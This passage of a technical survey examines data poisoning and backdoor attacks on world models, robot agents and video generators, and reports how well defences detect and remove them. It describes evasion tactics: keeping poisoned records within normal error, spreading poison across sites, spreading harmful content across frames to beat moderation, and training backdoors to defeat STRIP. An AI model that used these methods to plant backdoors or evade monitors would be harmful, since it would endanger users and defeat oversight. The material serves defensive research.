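Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider only into the first halves of training windows. If the windows overlap, as the counts in the paper suggest, the same frame can fall in the first half of one window and the second half of another. Some frames would then appear in the training data both with the rider and without him, and comparing the copies would reveal the discrepancy without any outside reference.

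Hashes are much less useful for new recordings, which have no earlier version to compare against. A robot or car could cryptographically sign its recordings as it makes them, so that any later edit would invalidate the signature. Signatures would protect against someone who breaks into the storage, but not against SWAAP's attacker if he had compromised the logging software and altered the data before it was signed. They also wouldn't help with a picture that an artist had treated with Nightshade before posting it, because the poisoned file is the original.

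### Knowing where the data came from

Liu and colleagues list provenance among the security properties of a world model, and say that its logs, maps and other feedback should remain "attributable and trustworthy". Records of origin can establish attribution more easily than trustworthiness. They may show which vehicle recorded a clip, who handled it and which programs changed it, but they can't show that the scene is typical, that the caption is correct or that an insider was honest.

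Records of where each picture came from can, however, make a weak filter much more useful. Suppose all 300 poisoned pictures in the earlier example came from one website. The filter would flag about 30 of 300 clean pictures, give or take five, but it would flag about 141 of these, far too many to be chance. The developer could then drop the whole site instead of searching through 10,111 flagged pictures one by one.

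A site with no poisoned pictures can also have a high rate. For example, an artist with an unusual style might have a whole portfolio that produces high losses, so the developer would still need to look at the pictures or apply a specialised detector. An attacker who expected this check could spread the poison across many accounts, with perhaps three poisoned pictures on each of 100 sites, so that no single site would stand out. Artists who coordinated to poison the same concept would have the same effect without trying to hide, since each would post only a few pictures of it.

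### What a clean reference set can't cover

Nearly all of these tests depend on data or a model that the developer already trusts. The loss filter needs a clean model, LightShed needs clean pictures to make its training pairs, and the CUSUM test needed ten times as many clean transitions as the fine-tuning set contained. If poison has already entered the reference data, the test may treat it as normal.

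Older data can make a safer reference set. A picture that a company collected before January 2024 can't have been altered with the public release of Nightshade. But old data doesn't contain recent products, places or events, so comparing new data with it produces false alarms for the things an update is supposed to add.

For robots, a developer could record a small reference set under supervision, with trusted equipment and staff. This set shows normal behaviour well in the situations it covers, but if it contains no yellow-helmeted riders, it offers no direct comparison for the poisoned clips. The developer would then have to record the same kind of scene again and check whether the rider really disappears.

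## Detecting and removing corruption during and after training

Some poisoned data will get past any filter, so a developer also needs ways to detect its effects in the finished model. Ordinary quality tests are bad at this because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt out of 100,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and even then, one strange picture in 1,000 would barely change the average score. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts, and no realistic number would be enough if the trigger were a made-up word.

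In designing the BadDreamer attack, Shuai and colleagues assume that the developer checks picture quality and driving on ordinary scenes but doesn't exhaustively test rare ones. A buyer of a world model could also miss a backdoor with ordinary tests, since three of the four backdoored models checked for *When the World Lies* looked normal on clean data. Even over seven-step predictions, a backdoored model drifted only slightly more than a clean one. A buyer would need a clean copy of the same model to notice the difference.

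Clean tests work better against attacks without a trigger, such as Nightshade and SWAAP, because the damage shows in ordinary use.

### Dropping the samples that fit worst

TRIM tries to limit the damage during training, without deciding for certain which samples are poisoned. It fits a model to the data, ranks the samples by their errors, drops those with the largest errors and fits again. For a world model $P_\psi$ and $n$ transitions, the aim is to find the parameters $\psi$ and the set $I$ of retained samples that give

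$$\min_{\psi,\,I}\ \sum_{i \in I} \big\| s'_i - P_\psi(s_i, a_i) \big\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad |I| = (1-\beta)\,n$$

where $s'_i$ is the recorded next state and $\beta$ is the share to discard.

TRIM works well when false records are far from the honest ones. If nine honest measurements average 1.0 and a false one is 5.0, the overall average is 1.4. Dropping the value furthest from that average brings it back to 1.0. But if the false value is 1.1 and the honest ones range from 0.8 to 1.3, TRIM drops an honest one.

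Hu and colleagues tested a version of TRIM that ranks transitions by their distance from a reference model's predictions. On the walking humanoid, with 10% of the records poisoned and $\beta$ at 0.2, SWAAP did more damage with TRIM than without it. The researchers suspect that the altered records led TRIM to discard clean ones. SWAAP keeps its changes close to the model's natural error, so many altered records could be closer to the predictions than the average record.

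From 5,000 records, TRIM discards 1,000. Even if all of them were clean, the poisoned share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. Which records it discards may matter more than how many. The model could learn something new from those with large errors, and some of them may have been counteracting the poison.

### Three repairs tried on TrojanWorld

Other methods look for a backdoor in the finished model or try to remove it. Neural Cleanse was designed for classifiers. For each label, it searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a planted trigger.

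Fine-Pruning removes network units that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may use units that those inputs don't need. It then trains the remaining network on trusted data to repair any damage. SHINE, which was made for agents, uses explanations of a policy's decisions to find the features that a trigger probably affects, then retrains the policy to depend less on them.

*TrojanWorld* adapted all three defenses to a backdoored DreamerV3 agent on the Finger Spin task. The defender had clean data but didn't know the trigger or the target action. A low deviation from the target action means the attacker still has control.

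| Defence | Clean reward | Change in clean reward | Reward lost with trigger | Deviation, sphere visible | Deviation, sphere gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | – | 50% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-Pruning, 5% of units | 646 | −1% | 31% | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-Pruning, 15% of units | 614 | −6% | 28% | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438 | −33% | 54% | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 653 | −0.2% | 50% | 0.019 | 0.007 |

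Fine-Pruning helped the agent recover once the sphere had gone, but had almost no effect while it was visible. Tripling the share of pruned units helped little more and reduced clean reward further. Pruning or retraining can apparently disturb the parts of the network that produce the lasting effect, but not those that produce the immediate response.

SHINE reduced the clean reward by a third and left the attacker's control intact. One likely reason is that SHINE corrects policies, whereas TrojanWorld does not alter the policy. Neural Cleanse tests labels one by one, which is difficult with continuous actions because they have no short list of labels. The results come from one task, with ten runs per condition, and the attack's own designers adapted the defences. A repair designed specifically for world models might work better.

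### Stopping the steering but not the failure

*When the World Lies* tests more repairs on both a planner and a policy. Besides clean fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, it tests Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which disturbs the network's units to find and remove the most sensitive ones. It also tests Neural Attention Distillation, which briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal attention.

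The planner's task was Reacher, and the policy's task was walking. An action counts as "on target" here if its cosine similarity with the attacker's action is above 0.8.

| Repair | Planner's success, clean | Planner's success, trigger | Planner's actions on target | Policy's reward, clean | Policy's reward, trigger | Policy's actions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 11% | 95% | 961 | 42 | 100% |
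| Clean fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39% | 946 | 24 | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning, 10% | 82% | 7% | 39% | 947 | 42 | 100% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 77% | 5% | 62% | 920 | 22 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% | 16% | 23% | 197 | 6 | 0% |
| Attention distillation | 67% | 5% | 27% | 953 | 42 | 100% |

Several repairs made the planner follow the target less often, but none restored its performance. The red patch used as the trigger cut even a clean Reacher model's success to 52%, so a perfect repair wouldn't bring success with the trigger back to 80%, but the repaired planners succeeded at most 16% of the time. Pruning 20% of the policy's units stopped the attacker from choosing the robot's actions, but the robot still failed whenever the trigger appeared.

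The researchers argue that such repairs suit classifiers, in which a small group of neurons may hold the backdoor. In their attack, the trigger causes the model to produce a false chain of predictions. Clean data contains no pictures with the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly correct how the model responds to them.

The researchers also adapted DECREE, a method that reconstructs triggers for encoders by searching for a small change that makes many different pictures produce nearly the same internal state. When they supplied the state the attacker had chosen, the scores separated backdoored models (0.51 to 0.89) from clean ones (0.03 to 0.20) completely. A real buyer wouldn't know that state. Without it, a different score ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 for backdoored models and from 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold could separate them.

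### Retraining a video generator

BadVideo's backdoor also survived retraining. Wang and colleagues trained backdoored generators on clean clips for up to 100 passes, using a set a tenth the size of the original fine-tuning set. All three versions of the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The content of the clean set probably matters more than its size. A tenth of the original set is 100 clips, so 100 passes expose the model to clean clips 10,000 times, compared with 40,000 exposures to poisoned clips during the attack. If the trigger is a rare word, more clean clips may not help. A trigger such as "camera pans slowly" should be easier to unlearn, because a developer can collect ordinary clips with that caption. The retraining test doesn't establish this, and the developer would first have to suspect the phrase.

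### Reading the denoising process

A user who can't repair a generator can still try to catch the prompts that activate its backdoor. According to *BadBlocks* (2025), Elijah was the first defence designed for backdoors in diffusion models, and T2IShield was the first for triggers in text. Early attacks added a pattern to the starting noise, and Elijah looked for the resulting shift in the noise's distribution.

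T2IShield checks the attention maps that connect words with parts of a picture. Each word normally has its own map, but in the older backdoored models the trigger dominated the other words' maps and made them alike, which T2IShield treats as a warning. UFID, which needs no access to the network's internals, makes small changes to a prompt, generates several pictures and checks whether they stay suspiciously similar.

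Later detectors follow image generation over time. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tracks how attention to the end-of-prompt token changes as the image forms. NaviT2I hides one word at a time and measures how much the network's early activity changes. A word may be a trigger if hiding it has a far larger effect than its meaning would explain.

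These methods work less well when the trigger is a natural sentence, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, found. Their own detector, SET, disturbs the model on purpose. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a number $\lambda$ before the network uses them:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

Here $V$ carries the information from the words, and $R^{\lambda}$ is the response that guides the picture. At $\lambda = 1$, the model works as usual. SET changes $\lambda$, records how the response shifts at each denoising step, and flags prompts whose shifts differ from those of clean prompts. On average, its AUC was 9.1% higher and its accuracy 6.5% higher than the best earlier detector's.

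A newer detector, NDDL, learns what normal denoising looks like. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, summarize the attention, the latent code and the predicted noise at each step as a short list of numbers, $r_t$. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. The error is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\| r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1} \big\|_2^2$$

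where $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over short stretches of the process and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. It flags the prompt if the score is too far above the usual level for clean prompts. To find the trigger, it replaces each word in turn with one that carries little meaning, and checks which replacements lower the score.

This resembles the residual test for robot data and has the same weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if the network's prediction of a normal step is off by at most $\eta$ and the backdoor shifts that step by $\delta$, the observed error is at least $\delta - \eta$. The error is therefore certain to exceed the normal range only if $\delta$ is more than twice $\eta$. A backdoor with smaller shifts could go unnoticed, as SWAAP's altered records did.

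Some defences also try to neutralize the backdoor. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses the consistency of the noise over time for both detection and repair. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt as a caption that is distant in meaning but should produce a similar-looking picture, and adds unobtrusive details. It doesn't need to detect a trigger or access the model's weights, and it works particularly well against attacks on the text encoder.

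There is much less evidence for video. T2IShield and UFID did poorly when Wu and colleagues tested them on BadAction. SET and NDDL might do better, because a frozen clip could change the denoising process even though the trigger isn't in the prompt, but their published experiments cover image generators.

UFID would probably have difficulty detecting BadVideo too, because most of the attack's videos keep the requested scene, so different prompts should still give different videos. Wang and colleagues tested a cruder way to break the trigger, by inserting characters into prompts, covering parts of them or swapping words. The backdoor still worked after small changes, and large changes destroyed much of the requested content.

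### Single frames and whole clips

Another option is to check the finished video. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's video generator Sora, which checked one frame per second. BadVideo is designed to pass such checks.

The researchers therefore gave several models multiple frames from each backdoored video, first with a general moderation request and then with a warning that harmful content might develop over time or be spread across frames.

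| Model | Detected without the warning | Detected with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 12% |
| Omni-Moderation | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 0% |

The two specialized moderation models caught nothing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a category for content that changes over time. GPT-4o's result depended heavily on the number of frames:

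| Frames checked | Videos detected | Tokens processed | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 360 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 615 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 1,140 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 25% | 2,170 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 52% | 4,214 | 12.6 |

Checking 16 frames took 4.5 times as long as checking one and caught 26 times as many videos. At the same number of tokens per frame, checking all 240 frames of a ten-second clip would take about 62,000 tokens. A moderator could use far fewer by sampling frames, but the test suggests that a sparse sample would miss many attacks.

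These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat with the much stronger models of 2026. They also don't include a false positive rate, so it's unclear how many harmless videos GPT-4o would flag because of the warning. But in the main BadVideo experiments, the judge model found the attacker's content in more than 80% of videos when the researchers told it exactly what to look for. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing what to look for rather than recognizing it.

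Asking a model to find anything the prompt didn't mention did not distinguish backdoored videos from clean ones. In a test with 50 of each, this check flagged 18% of the backdoored videos and 22% of the clean ones. Every generated video contains details the prompt didn't mention, so their presence isn't evidence of an attack.

### Watching a world model's mistakes

A robot has a check that a video generator lacks, because it can compare each prediction with what happens next. Hu and colleagues measured this error after the SWAAP attack as

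$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\big\| s_{t+1} - P_\psi(s_t, a_t) \big\|_2}{\big\| s_{t+1} \big\|_2}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The error rose on all twelve tasks, often by far more than the residuals in the training data had.

| Task | Error, clean model | Error after SWAAP | Increase | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, walking | 0.056 | 0.061 | 9% | 6% |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.092 | 0.110 | 20% | 11% |
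| Dog, running | 0.052 | 0.064 | 23% | 25% |
| Cheetah, running | 0.026 | 0.036 | 38% | 4% |
| Arm, playing soccer | 0.033 | 0.064 | 94% | 14% |
| Arm, pushing | 0.080 | 0.171 | 114% | 8% |
| Arm, lifting a cube | 0.019 | 0.068 | 258% | 9% |

On the pushing task, the attack had barely changed the residuals in the data but more than doubled the finished model's error, so monitoring that error would have given a clear warning. However, the size of the error doesn't reliably indicate the harm. The running dog lost a quarter of its reward with a modest increase in error, while the cheetah lost little with a larger one. A raised error doesn't prove poisoning either, since a worn joint or an unfamiliar floor could also raise it.

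Hu and colleagues call monitoring a late defence because the robot may do harm before anyone diagnoses the problem. A developer could reduce that risk by running each updated model under supervision and comparing its errors with the previous version's. This should help against SWAAP, which affects ordinary operation, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the trial.

### When the attacker knows the defence

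How much a test proves depends on what each side knew about the other.

| Test | Did the defence use knowledge of this attack? | Did the attacker prepare for this kind of defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs on TrojanWorld | No | No |
| Clean retraining on BadVideo | No | No |
| Single-frame moderation on BadVideo | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o with the warning on BadVideo | Yes | No |
| TRIM on SWAAP | No | Yes, by keeping errors normal |

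The repairs failed against attackers who hadn't tried to resist them, so they are unlikely to work against attackers who do. GPT-4o's 52% is uncertain because attackers who expected a multi-frame check could test their videos on the same model first and might get more of them through. Li and colleagues report that SET, an image detector, also beat its rivals in adaptive tests, which take the detector into account.

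*When the World Lies* gives the clearest example of what such preparation can do. The team adapted STRIP, a detector that blends each incoming picture with other pictures. If $x$ is the camera picture and $b_i$ is one of eight clean ones, the blends are

$$\tilde{x}_i = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,b_i$$

The planner chooses an action for each blend. If the picture is clean, the actions vary from blend to blend. A strong trigger still works after blending and keeps producing the same action, so unusually similar actions suggest an attack.

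A detector that compared the planner's actions separated triggered from clean pictures with an AUC of 1.00 when the trigger was a red patch, but only 0.72 when it was faint noise. It also needed nine rounds of planning for every step, too many for a robot that has to react in real time. The researchers then used their knowledge of the attack to improve the detector. Their backdoor sends every triggered picture to the same internal state, so the new version compared the encoder's outputs instead. It needed much less computation and reached an AUC of 1.00 for both triggers.

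A modified version of the attack trained the backdoored model to treat blended pictures as clean while still responding to the trigger in unblended ones. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.49, no better than chance. The attacker still took control in 96% of triggered runs, and the model's performance on clean inputs didn't drop.

Even with a perfect detector, a moving car or walking robot that relies on a world model needs a fallback, such as a separate controller that can bring it to a safe stop without using the suspect model. An image service can refuse a suspicious prompt, but a car or robot has to do something at every step.
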